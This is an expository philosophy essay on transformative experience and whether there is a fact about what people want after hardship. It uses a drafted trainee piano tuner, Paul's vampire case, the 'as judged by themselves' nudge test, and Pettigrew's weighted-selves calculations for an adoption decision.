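# Transformative experience and whether there is a fact about what people want when they face hardship

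## How an ordeal can change the preferences used to judge it

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about most. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in a 2014 book, and others have since applied it to parenthood, emigration, religious conversion and illness. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, lists going to war, losing a loved one and facing a serious illness as examples, so many transformative experiences are also ordeals. A person who dreads an ordeal may come out of it with values that favour it, but if they had escaped it, they might have become someone glad to have missed it. This raises the question of whether there is any fact about what that person really wants.

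Joan is twenty and learning to be a piano tuner when the army drafts her for a year in the infantry. She dreads the cold, the shouting, the nights without sleep, and a year away from a trade she loves. She has an old knee injury, and an army doctor could reasonably either exempt her or decline to. If the doctor declines, then two years later Joan is a veteran who values endurance and the people who carried her pack when she could not, and she thinks her younger self was a little timid. If the doctor exempts her, she becomes a tuner who values patience and working alone, and she feels lucky to have avoided the habit of obedience she associates with barracks life. There are then three points of view, Joan's before the draft and one at the end of each path, but only one of the two later Joans will ever exist.

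### What changes in an ordeal

Paul (2019), in her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, separates two kinds of change. An epistemic change comes from a kind of experience the person has never had before and must have to know what it is like. This necessity is physical, because human language and human minds are such that no description can replace the experience. A personal change alters a core preference or how someone defines the kind of person they are. A first taste of durian, the pungent fruit that Crockett borrows from Paul as an example, brings an epistemic change without altering the eater's character. Only an experience that brings both kinds of change is transformative in Paul's strict sense, and even then she holds that the person who comes out is, strictly speaking, the same person who went in.

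Paul also proposes a way that the epistemic change leads to the personal one. Once people know what something is like, they can imagine situations that involve it, and what they discover by doing so changes their values. Joan learns what the fourth night without sleep is like, and what it is like when a stranger takes half her load. She can then imagine depending on people in a way she could not before, and she finds that she wants that. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the personal change might instead arise alongside the epistemic one, and Crockett treats the matter as an open question for experiment.

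Ordeals can plausibly cause both changes. Pain and grief tend to surprise people even when they see the event coming; nobody can feel in advance what the death of someone close will be like. Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2020), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also found that people judge negative and unwanted changes to the self to be more drastic than welcome ones, because they expect their future selves to develop for the better. This finding concerns how people think about change and does not measure how far their preferences actually move.

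Crockett also raises the possibility that an experience can make a person lose their grasp of what things were like for them beforehand. If so, the veteran Joan may have gained knowledge but no longer know how much she used to value quiet, and she would have less reason than she thinks to be confident that she now sees the matter properly.

### Decisions with no standpoint outside them

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached much the same trouble a generation before Paul, starting from decision theory. On the standard account, which Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, sets out, an agent considers the possible outcomes *o* of each act *A*, assigns each outcome a value *V* and a probability given the act, and picks the act with the highest expected value:

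EV(*A*) = Σ P(*o* | *A*) × *V*(*o*)

The formula has room for one *V*. Joan has three, and they rank the outcomes differently.

Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, thought that decision theory fits middle-sized decisions much as Newtonian physics fits middle-sized objects. She called very big personal decisions cases of opting and said they have four features. First, they are core-affecting, or likely to transform a person's beliefs and values abruptly. Second, they are irrevocable, because going back is impossible or ruinous. Part of her reason is conceptual: someone whose core has changed can wish to be back before the choice only in the way one might wish to be a Rothschild. Third, the person knows when choosing that the decision has both of these features. Fourth, the rejected option keeps a shadowy presence afterwards, and the person often judges how life has gone by comparing it with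 that option.

Ullmann-Margalit excluded turning points imposed from outside, and gave a military draft as one example. Joan's call-up is therefore not a case of opting, although her decision whether to ask for the letter might be. Ullmann-Margalit also excluded choices that people make in an official role about the lives of others, which rules out the doctor's decision. But these exclusions concern who decides, and the break between Joan's old values and her new ones is the same whether she chooses the change or someone else imposes it.

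According to Ullmann-Margalit, a big decision troubles a theory of reason because it changes how a person assigns values in the first place, including what they notice, what they treat as evidence and what stands in the foreground. This layer lies between general principles, such as the instruction to maximise expected utility, which can survive a big decision intact, and particular probabilities and utilities, which shift all the time. When only a few of these probabilities and utilities shift, theorists following Richard Jeffrey can calculate the rest from the old assignments. A big decision shifts too many at once for anyone to derive the new scheme from the old.

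An act is rational only relative to someone's beliefs and desires. The old and new sets yield different assessments, and Ullmann-Margalit finds no further set from which to compare them. The chooser has to decide from inside what she calls "the prison of his present rationality base". She suggested dividing the big step into small reversible ones, as couples do when they live together before marrying, but much hardship can't be divided this way.

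A note in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. He was now content with preferences he had earlier preferred not to have. This makes it awkward to say whether he chose rightly, and Ullmann-Margalit responds with the questions "Who is asking?" and "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

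### Four ways for there to be no fact

Joan clearly wants the letter. It is unclear whether that preference, or any other, has authority over all three Joans, and whether she would still have it if she knew everything about both lives. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, raise this question of authority for welfare economists, who often model one person as several selves and must then say which self counts.

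One could reject this doubt by following Isaacs, who holds, as Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, that standard decision theory uses only present preferences, so a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one. This gives Joan a rule for acting, but it has odd consequences. A writer on OUPblog imagines an offer of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns eighty. Under this rule, someone who loves Disney World now should pay a lot for the pass, even if they fully expect to care very little about it at eighty.

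Paul's own puzzle is narrower than the one about authority. She remarks in her 2015 paper that expected values are sometimes metaphysically indeterminate, meaning that nothing settles them, and then assumes for simplicity that the ones in her example are not. Her subject is ignorance. The sentence "there is no fact about what Joan wants" could express ignorance, loosely speaking, but it could also express three other claims:

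- The fact exists and nobody knows it. Joan would choose the army if she knew what it was like, and neither she nor anyone else can tell.
- Each self has a preference and there is none overall. The veteran is for serving, the tuner is for staying home, and nothing makes either of them the voice of Joan as a whole.
- The preference has not formed yet. Joan at twenty has no view on whether to become someone who leans on other people.
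- Nothing settles what she would have wanted on the path not taken. Joan served, and there is no truth about whether, with the letter, she would have been glad of it.

Better prediction could remove a person's ignorance about what an ordeal will be like. It could help somewhat, though less than one might hope, when the person has not yet formed a preference or when the question concerns a path they did not take. It cannot settle a disagreement between who the person was before the ordeal and who they are after it.

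### Whether anyone can know beforehand

The dispute over whether people can imagine such experiences in advance concerns only the hidden fact. Paul's model is the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she does not know what seeing red is like, so she does not know whether she will find it joyous or frightening. Asking people who have had the experience may not help much. In Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of the 2014 book, the reader's friends have all become vampires and warmly recommend it, but they now have the preferences of vampires. Veterans who assure Joan that the army was good for them are in a similar position.

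Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, calls Paul's claim simply false of parenthood. She had a sister seven years younger and a close friend with a baby, and when her own child arrived, loving the child felt much as she had imagined. Harman grants that a woman cannot know beforehand whether her pregnancy will be easy or hard, but argues that she may well know what each would be like. Harman also argues that people can learn that something is valuable without knowing what it is like. For example, if everyone who opens a mysterious box reports an amazing experience and seems to live better afterwards, it is rational to open the box. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, likewise hold that people can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience before they have it.

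Harman cautions that being glad something happened is an unreliable guide to whether it made one's life better. Someone who grew up deaf may reasonably be glad to be the person she is, and may not identify with the hearing person she would have become, even if that other life would have gone better for her. The veteran's gladness could likewise be reasonable without showing that service was good for Joan. Harman thinks testimony is still useful evidence, because one can ask people why they are glad and find out whether attachment to their actual life is the only reason.

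In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) challenges the notion of a new kind of experience. People who have attempted Everest say that it changes your life. But for a climber who has already done Half Dome, Mount Whitney and Kilimanjaro, and who knows all about crampons and oxygen masks, the only new kind of experience seems to be "climbing Everest". If kinds are that narrow, eating each new strawberry is a new kind of experience too. Kind thinks that people can often imagine unfamiliar experiences by adding to, subtracting from and modifying the ones they have had, which Kind calls imaginative scaffolding. Joan, for example, might start from a wet week of camping and a bad boss.

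According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arpaly (2020) blames ignorance like Joan's on "crappy" imaginations. People often fail to think of an important detail, such as that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. Worse, they overrate their imagination and so dismiss good testimony, as when a family refuses to believe a relative's account of depression. On this view, Joan really is ignorant, but she could in principle overcome her ignorance.

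Paul replied that Harman may already have had the transformative experience, through her sister and her friend. This saves the definition, but it means that whether an ordeal is transformative depends on who is facing it and what they have lived through. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul still maintains that individuals cannot accurately imagine and evaluate these experiences in the way they ordinarily would. Her case is strongest when someone gains or loses a whole sense, because that person has no similar experience to build on.

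Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the view that transformative experiences are especially hard to forecast, but it does not show that the forecasts are good, and it concerns forecasts of feelings, not of values. Someone may also be unable to infer her own chances from statistics about other people, as Moss (2018) illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who cannot rule out declining one does not know that her own chance is a half. Joan would face the same difficulty with a survey of veterans, because she does not know which veterans she resembles. Even so, the critics seem to have the better of the argument for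 an ordeal like hers, because so many people have lived through it and described it that she can find out a lot.

### What better prediction leaves open

Suppose a perfect forecaster tells Joan exactly what each life would be like and what she would value in it. She would understand the disagreement between the veteran and the tuner in more detail, but they would still disagree. A decision-maker could combine the selves by giving each a share of influence, but the forecasts wouldn't determine how large the shares should be. It also isn't obvious that a fully informed Joan would break the tie, since she would have to use somebody's values to weigh the information.

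Experiments on minor choices support the idea that a preference may not exist until someone asks for it. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) describe a study in which a professor announces a poetry reading. People who first considered whether they would pay $10 to attend saw the event more positively than people who first considered whether they would attend if they were paid $10. In other studies, people's preference between two gambles reverses depending on whether they choose between them or price each one. McCoy and Ullman conclude that people often construct their preferences on the spot, and suggest that people may never have had the stable preferences that a transformative experience supposedly overturns.

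That goes too far for Joan's dread, which no change of wording would remove, but it is more plausible for the life she has never tried. In a talk on the same material as *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul says that the utility of tasting durian is, in a certain sense, not defined for someone who has never eaten it, so they cannot quite have a preference between durian and pineapple based on taste. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, describes choices that transform the chooser without any later event. When a person's other reasons leave the matter open, they can create a further reason by an act of will, and in choosing, they become someone for whom that choice is right. A forecaster could foresee all this and tell Joan what she will come to want. The forecast would be true of next year, but at twenty she would still have no preference for it to uncover. If her answer depends on how the question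 is worded, the forecaster can correctly predict a different answer for each wording.

Suppose Joan served. It is harder still to say whether she would have been glad of the letter had it come, because she might have received it in many ways and the following two years might have gone in many ways. In some of these histories she becomes a fine tuner. In others her teacher falls ill, she drifts out of the trade, and she envies the friends who went. If she is glad in nearly all of them, it seems fair to say that she would have been glad. If the histories are more evenly divided, the statement may be neither true nor false. The best forecast is then the proportion of histories in which she is glad, and there is no further fact about whether she would have been.

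Being unable to check what someone would have wanted is different from there being no fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf infant will receive a cochlear implant, usually before the age of three. An adult who grew up in a Deaf community cannot assign a subjective value to the hearing life, and an adult with the implant cannot assign one to the Deaf life, so neither seems able to claim that the other life would have been better. This limits what each of them can know and compare. Concluding that there is no fact requires the further claim that the unlived life was open, meaning that several different people, with different regrets, could equally well have come of it. Records of conscripts who did get their letters might show how often people like Joan were glad, but however many there were, they would not show whether there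 is anything further to know about Joan.

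## A nudge that its target would approve of either way

In Paul's vampire case, everyone who could advise the chooser has already changed. The reader of *Becoming a Vampire* gets one chance to become a vampire, through a quick and painless bite. Modern vampires leave people alone and drink the blood of cows and chickens. They are strong and immortal and have senses that humans lack, but they must keep out of the sun. All the reader's friends, who used to share most of the reader's interests and opinions, have accepted the bite. They say that they would never go back and that life now has a purpose it didn't have before, but that they can't explain this to a human.

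The friends are sincere, but they are judging the bite with tastes that it gave them. A reader who refuses will presumably keep human tastes, still enjoying breakfast in the sun and not wanting to drink a cow's blood. Nobody in the story has refused, so the reader hears only from people who were bitten, but a contented human would be just as biased.

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) gives a more ordinary version. Someone who thinks of herself as essentially child-free learns that people who become parents come to value parenthood far above the life they had. If she aims only for the future she will rate most highly, she should give up her present self for the parent she would become. Paul thinks rationality could in this way require a kind of self-alienation.

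### The "as judged by themselves" test

Governments and employers face the same difficulty when they steer people's choices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges, such as reminders, warnings and automatic enrolment, which make one option more likely to be chosen while leaving the others open. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they said that nudges should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that the goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgments are good but imperfect evidence of it. He accepts that nudging is paternalistic and wants the test to limit the paternalism. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination.

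In the test that Pettigrew (2022) describes in *Nudging for changing selves*, a planner asks whether the person, after the nudge, would be glad of it if they had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no biases or lapses of logic. The test is hypothetical because nobody can give people unlimited powers of reasoning. The person must be glad that someone nudged them, not only glad of the choice they made, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

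Many nudges clearly have the approval of the people they target. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders. In another, Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets finally get him to stop. Both men wanted the result beforehand and like it afterwards. Sunstein puts harder cases in a separate category, where people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or where the nudge itself shapes what they come to prefer.

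### How both nudges pass

In *As Judged by Themselves*, a paper they first circulated in 2019, Paul and Sunstein (2025) place transformative choices in this harder category. Their reasoning can be applied to Joan, the conscript with the bad knee. Suppose she will apply for a medical exemption only if the recruiting office makes it easy. The office can enclose the application form with her call-up papers or make her write in for one.

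1. Under the test, the office must consider what Joan would think after the nudge.
2. If the office leaves out the form, Joan serves. The year changes her values, and the veteran is glad that applying was a nuisance.
3. If the office encloses the form, Joan stays at home. Her values develop around tuning pianos, and she is glad the form was there.
4. Each nudge therefore passes in the judgment of the person who results from it.
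5. The office can't do both, and the test contains no rule for choosing between two nudges that pass.

Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test is indeterminate for such choices, because people might be happy either way. The idealised conditions make no difference, since a perfectly informed veteran would still judge by a veteran's preferences.

The word "might" matters because whether people would approve either way has to be established case by case. If conscripts like Joan nearly always came home bitter, and those with exemptions were nearly always content, the test would favour enclosing the form. Sunstein makes a similar point about Gretchen, whose employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria. She starts eating salad and likes it, but if she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed. So the test can rule out some options even when it leaves more than one.

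For Pettigrew, the problem is that asking people afterwards whether they approve of a nudge can give the wrong answer. In his example, a man prefers to stay child-free until the government nudges him to adopt. He bonds with the child and is glad, so the nudge passes the test. Yet it looks illegitimate, because the government changed his ends instead of helping him reach the ones he had. The example fits with Paul and Sunstein's conclusion, since the man would also have been glad if the government had left him alone. Asking him beforehand as well would block the nudge, but it would also let people veto any change they dread, even one that would turn out well. Pettigrew finds other faults with this repair and proposes weighing a person's different selves against one another.

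### Consent that arrives afterwards

Philosophers of paternalism considered later approval long before anyone spoke of nudges. In a 1972 article, Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. He called this "future-oriented consent", meaning that the child's later approval is what counts (quoted in Chwang, 2009, *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*).

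Dworkin did not develop the idea further, but Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a theory on it, based on people's actual consent. On her account, as Van De Veer (1979) reports in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, people may consent before or after the interference. It is also enough if they are disposed afterwards to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. But Carter added that later consent does not count if the intervention itself produced it. Without some such condition, anyone could justify an assault by brainwashing the victim into approving of it.

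John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows later consent at its most convincing. An officer sees someone about to step onto the bridge and, with no time to shout a warning, grabs him. The man will be grateful once he learns the bridge is unsafe. His gratitude comes from a desire to stay alive that he had before he was grabbed. Carter's condition excludes the vampires' gratitude because it comes from the bite.

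The same condition seems to exclude the veteran's approval, since the army gave her the values she approves with. But if enclosing the form is also an intervention, the condition excludes the tuner's approval too, because enclosing it led to the years at home that made her content. Without either approval, the office is no better able to choose. It could treat one life as the baseline, meaning what happens when nobody interferes. This might work for the vampire case, but Joan's baseline is unclear because the army has already drafted her, and the ordinary course of events now leads to the barracks.

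Carter's condition may also rule out grown children's approval of how they were raised, because their parents instilled many of the values behind that approval. Chwang, who takes this point from Haley Richmond, doesn't regard normal child-rearing as cheating. He suggests looking at how the consent came about, since brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning and other ways of changing someone's mind need not. He leaves open exactly which causes are acceptable, but both Joans could qualify on any reasonable list, because the veteran has had two years to think about the people who carried her pack and the tuner has had as long to think about her trade. A strict condition on causes therefore excludes both approvals, and a looser one admits both.

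Chwang also warns against treating gladness as consent. Suppose a poisonous scorpion crawls unnoticed into someone's bag, and a prankster then throws the bag into a river. The owner can be glad that the prankster did it and still demand money for the ruined bag. Likewise, the veteran might be glad of her year in the infantry and still resent the office for making the form hard to get.

### Reasoning from future gladness

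Harman (2009) criticised the first-person form of this argument in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, several years before her reply to Paul. People use it all the time, often sensibly. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and took this as a reason to work.

The same reasoning fails in an example that Pettigrew adapts from Harman. Deborah wants to have a baby and must choose between trying now and waiting three months. She has a virus, and if she conceives while she has it, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If she conceives now, she will come to love the child she has and prefer its existence to that of a healthier child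 she never knew. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but this is plainly a bad reason to conceive now.

Harman thinks that preferences like Deborah's later one are perfectly reasonable, not a sign that love has warped her judgment. The mistake is to apply them before their basis exists, since Deborah doesn't love either child yet. This mistake relies on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which says that people who expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be no worse placed to know or to evaluate things, should have it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth. But whom we love changes over time, and so does what it is reasonable to prefer. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace takes a similar view of disability. In a passage quoted in Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret*, he sees no inconsistency in people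 being glad of their own disability while choosing that their children not have it.

If Deborah waits, she will love the other child and be glad of that instead. Harman argues that someone who would be glad of either choice can still choose wrongly, because one option may be much worse. Her example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl would be glad of a child she had now, and equally glad later of a child born in her twenties, but having one now would still be unreasonable because her life will go so much better if she waits.

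The strength of the approval can't settle the matter either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased with her good sense. A planner who went by how strongly she would approve would therefore recommend the fifth child.

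Harman also applies the argument to hardship. Someone can reasonably not want a terrible, life-changing experience to happen, even if they would reasonably prefer afterwards that it had. In another of her examples, a potential recruit to the peacetime Army Reserves doesn't mind being a bit lazy and likes to challenge authority, but would come to value toughness and obedience after joining. Harman denies that expecting to be glad later is a good reason to enlist. Joan's case is closer to the recruit's than to Deborah's. The cancer gives Deborah a reason to wait that doesn't depend on how she will feel, but it is hard to name any such reason that would settle which life is better for Joan.

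Harman says that when the reasoning is good, the person will be glad because of the same facts that make the act worth doing now. For example, working on the paper really was more important than the film. Caspar Hare suggested a simpler rule to her, which resembles Carter's condition: nobody may justify an act by appealing to a preference that they will have only if they perform it. Harman doubts that this rule excludes every bad case of such reasoning. There might be an act that a person ought to perform but would reasonably regret, and would reasonably be glad to have avoided. They would then prefer having avoided it whatever they did, so Hare's rule would allow them to appeal to that preference, even though doing so would lead them to avoid an act they ought to perform. Harman leaves open whether anyone could be in this position.

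In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) retells a supposedly true story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family. When he was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and on television the old man blessed him for it. The father may well have foreseen this gratitude, but he was still wrong to do it. Howard argues that a child's later attitudes can help to justify a parent's decision only if the parent considers all the relevant futures, including the one in which the boy's legs are never broken. This is an improvement because it stops a parent from looking only at the future that suits the plan. Comparing futures can also reveal regret, and *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* argues that predicted regret can rationally inform a decision. But if a person would approve either way, neither future contains regret, and comparing the person's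 later attitudes doesn't favor either choice.

### Thomas and his operation

Sunstein also describes Thomas, who starts without a preference, unlike the vampires and the veteran, whose experiences changed the preferences they had. Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have a risky operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose without it, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by having it, and he agrees again. In both worlds, Thomas thinks he is better off for having taken the advice.

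Sunstein offered this example in a debate with the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden had argued that the test makes sense in such cases only if people have latent preferences, meaning stable preferences hidden by their errors, which a planner would find by correcting for those errors. Sugden and his colleagues see no psychological basis for assuming that people have a rational self apart from their errors. A cafeteria display can influence people who are making no mistake, and then there is no error whose removal would reveal a different choice. Sunstein replied that people often do have prior preferences that bias or ignorance stops them from satisfying. For people like Thomas, who have none, he pointed to what they actually think after the nudge.

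*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) reproduces Sugden's answer. Thomas approves of the operation because the doctor has drawn his attention to its benefits. Shortly before it begins, he might read a medical website that focuses on the risks and wish he had refused. Sunstein isn't entitled to assume that Thomas's judgment stops depending on context once the doctor has spoken. If it still depends on context, a planner can't use it to decide which context to put him in.

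Sugden seems right about Thomas. Sunstein stipulates that Thomas will be content, but a choice of words is a flimsy basis for lasting contentment. The objection is much weaker for transformative experiences. A website can't restore a vampire's human tastes, and the veteran's respect for the people who helped her doesn't depend on how someone phrases the question. Her approval is as settled as Sunstein needs it to be. This makes the problem harder, because the tuner's approval is just as settled.

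### Welfare as a tie-breaker

Sunstein concluded from cases like Thomas's that there is "no escaping" some direct inquiry into people's welfare. Paul and Sunstein also think that a measure of welfare might break the tie in transformative cases, although they see serious questions about incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for ranking goods.

The suggestion is promising for Thomas, because his doctor can look up whether the operation lengthens or shortens life on average, and whether it relieves or causes pain. Another of Sunstein's characters, Mary, is happy with whichever health plan she is enrolled in by default, whether it is the cheap one with thin coverage or the expensive one with better coverage. A planner could estimate how well off she would be under each plan if she fell ill.

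It is harder to say what a planner should measure for Joan. Both of her later selves might rate their lives nine out of ten, but by different standards. The planner could instead track their daily moods, and might find that the tuner is more cheerful. But Harman warns against relying on such evidence for parenthood, which may lower everyday happiness and still be worth more overall because of its meaning. The planner could also list the goods in each life, but would then have to decide how much comradeship makes up for how much quiet.

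Neither life seems better than the other, but they don't seem equal either, as one would expect if their goods are incommensurable. If they were exactly equal, a small extra good, such as a hundred-dollar bonus for conscripts, would make the army the better life, which seems absurd. So we can't justify tossing a coin by calling the two lives equal.

Using a welfare measure as a tie-breaker also gives the final choice to the planner, who would make it according to a theory of a good life. In Paul and Sunstein's account, the original test is attractive because it reflects the liberal idea that choosers have authority over their own lives. The change may be tolerable, since the planner would choose only among outcomes that the person would endorse, but the person's own judgment would no longer determine which one is chosen.

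Another option Sunstein mentions is to find out what informed people typically select when they have to choose actively, without a default. That could work well for health plans. But in the vampire case, only vampires know what vampire life is like, so the humans who still have to choose are uninformed. Even if a planner could find well-informed conscripts for Joan's case, their choices would reflect the values people have before the army, and following those choices would mean siding with the earlier self.

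Comparing welfare will probably show which of two lives is better when they differ greatly in health, length or suffering, but probably not when they differ mainly in what the person comes to care about. Deborah's choice shows that one option can be better even when approval doesn't reveal which, so Paul and Sunstein's argument doesn't prove that the two choices are equally good. It proves only that predicting approval gives no reason to prefer an option when the person would approve of the other just as surely. If every vampire is glad of the bite and every remaining human is glad to have refused, the reader's approval will be sincere and perfectly predictable, but equally certain whichever option the reader takes. Likewise, the army doctor can truthfully tell Joan that she will be thankful one day, whether the doctor signs the letter or refuses to.

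## Weighing earlier and later selves: an adoption decision in numbers

If a person would approve of either outcome, a planner might still ask how much each of that person's selves would care. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that people should combine the values of all their selves, giving each self a share of influence. He wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. He approached that decision by treating himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified person.

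### Local and global utility

A local utility is a number for how much one self, at one time, values a whole possible life, including the part that has already happened. A global utility is the weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves who exist in that life:

G(*life*) = *w*₁ × *u*₁(*life*) + *w*₂ × *u*₂(*life*) + …

Each *u* is one self's local utility, each *w* is that self's weight, and the weights add up to one. Pettigrew argues that people should decide by global utilities, because whichever self makes a decision makes it on behalf of the others. Only selves who exist in a life count towards its score. A future parent's low opinion of the child-free life doesn't lower that life's score, because that parent never exists in it.

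People owe each of their earlier and later selves some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent, as someone who now thinks eating meat is deeply wrong might find the values of their meat-eating past self. They may owe extra weight to a past self whose sacrifices they now benefit from, or to the future selves the decision will affect most. Once they have met these obligations, they can favour the selves they identify with or divide the weight evenly.

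Many people already make choices that depend on such weights. Someone who pays £140 a month into a pension but could pay £200 is deciding how much their retired self matters, even if they never think of it that way.

### Happy Parent and Unhappy Parent

Pettigrew tests the proposal on two invented cases. In the first, Happy Parent, he assigns numbers to his example of the man the government nudges to adopt.

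| Happy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

Each later self prefers the life he has. Suppose the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self, because he hardly recognises himself in the parent he would become. Life as a parent then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The child-free life scores 12 whatever the weights are, because his present self and his later child-free self both value it at 12. Since 38 is greater than 12, he should adopt, although at the moment he would rather not.

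In Unhappy Parent, the man starts out valuing both lives highly and slightly prefers parenthood. Adopting would make him value his life much less, but he would value the child-free alternative even less.

| Unhappy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

With the same weights, life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and the child-free life scores 120. He should stay child-free, although he would rather adopt.

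Unhappy Parent also shows why it isn't enough for a planner to ask people both before and after a nudge whether they approve. This man would welcome a nudge to adopt beforehand, because he values parenthood at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. He would also be glad of it afterwards, because he would then value parenthood at 12 and being child-free at 8. If he stayed child-free, he would slightly regret it. Each answer compares two lives by the standards of one self, so none reflects how far his valuation of his own life would fall if he adopted. Pettigrew thinks the man would be better off with a life he values at 120 and slightly regrets than with one he prefers but values at only 12.

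Pettigrew therefore still applies the "as judged by themselves" test both before and after the adoption, but uses global utilities to answer it. Suppose that after adopting, the man gives three quarters of the weight to the parent he has become. In Happy Parent, his life as a parent scores 98, against 12 for not adopting, so the nudge passes both before and after. In Unhappy Parent, it scores 41 against 120, so the nudge fails both times.

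The weights at which these verdicts flip are easy to find. If *w* is the weight on the present self, the two lives tie in Happy Parent when

8*w* + 128(1 − *w*) = 12, which gives *w* = 116/120, or about 0.97.

They tie in Unhappy Parent when

128*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 120, which gives *w* = 108/116, or about 0.93.

The first man should therefore adopt unless he gives his present self more than about 97% of the weight, and the second should stay child-free unless he gives his present self more than about 93%. Both thresholds are far above 75%, so people who disagree widely about the weights could still agree about what each man should do.

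The tables assume that the man knows how adopting would change him. When people don't know this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew would have them weight each possible future self by its likelihood, which they might estimate from how other people's preferences changed. Suppose the man in Happy Parent would come to value parenthood at either 128 or zero. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, adopting has the higher value as long as the chance of 128 is above about 19%. A one-in-five chance of 128 would therefore justify adopting, even though he doesn't want to now and would probably come to value parenthood at zero.

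This is hard to accept, and it resembles Harman's case of the mother of four, in which the strength of later love favours the wrong choice. Pettigrew could reply that a local utility measures how much someone values a whole life, so a mother might love the child and still give her own life a low number. But in Happy Parent, the bond with the child raises the number from 8 to 128. Pettigrew also introduced the case as one where a government nudge towards adoption seems illegitimate, yet with these numbers his revised test approves the nudge. Anyone who agrees that the nudge seems illegitimate has to say either that the man may give his future self almost no weight or that strong attachment should count for less.

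### Weights that nobody has set

To apply the revised test, a government has to know the man's weights. Pettigrew thinks that if the man has set them, others can roughly infer them from what he says, how he has chosen before, and how other people behave. For example, if people tend to give little weight to future selves they don't identify with, and the man says he doesn't recognise himself in the parent he would become, he is probably giving that parent little weight.

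But he may never have set any weights. He would then have local utilities of 8, 12 and 128, but no global utility of 38, because nothing yet determines how to combine them. Many people seem to be in this position about their pensions, and Pettigrew suspects that it is also common among people whom nudges influence easily. He cites experiments by Carney and Banaji (2012), who found that people tend to prefer whichever salesperson or product they encounter first, even if the second follows within seconds. Such effects are probably strongest in people who start with no strong preference, because they either value the options about equally or have never thought about them.

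A weight can be missing in two ways. One man has never considered the question, but if asked to think it over, he would give his present self 98% and stay child-free. He hasn't formed a weight yet, but there is a fact about what it would be. Another man might settle on 98% after dinner with his child-free friends and on 75% after an afternoon with his nephews, and nothing about him determines which answer he would give if asked.

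Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge someone like the first man, but only towards the choice he would have reached himself. The government needs strong evidence that he would set his weights so that he assented both before and after the nudge. This evidence will probably be statistical, showing that nearly everyone with similar characteristics who has thought about the question sets the weights the same way. Pettigrew argues that relying on such evidence doesn't treat people as though their characteristics determined their ends, because we can predict that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain and still hold that they choose freely. He is less sure how to answer people who find the resulting ends inauthentic because the person would have adopted them for different reasons.

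Pettigrew rejects the view that a government may nudge people with unset weights without regard to how they would set them. His example is a man whom the government nudges into parenthood, though he would have favoured staying child-free if he had thought about it. Pettigrew objects to governments, and perhaps others with great power over people's lives, shaping what people want, and he compares this to party propaganda in schools. He doesn't think the nudge violates the man's autonomy, at least if autonomy requires only that people endorse their ends when they reflect on them and on how they came to have them, since the new parent does endorse his. Pettigrew's requirement of strong evidence also rules out nudging the man with no answer, since nobody can have evidence of how that man would set his weights.

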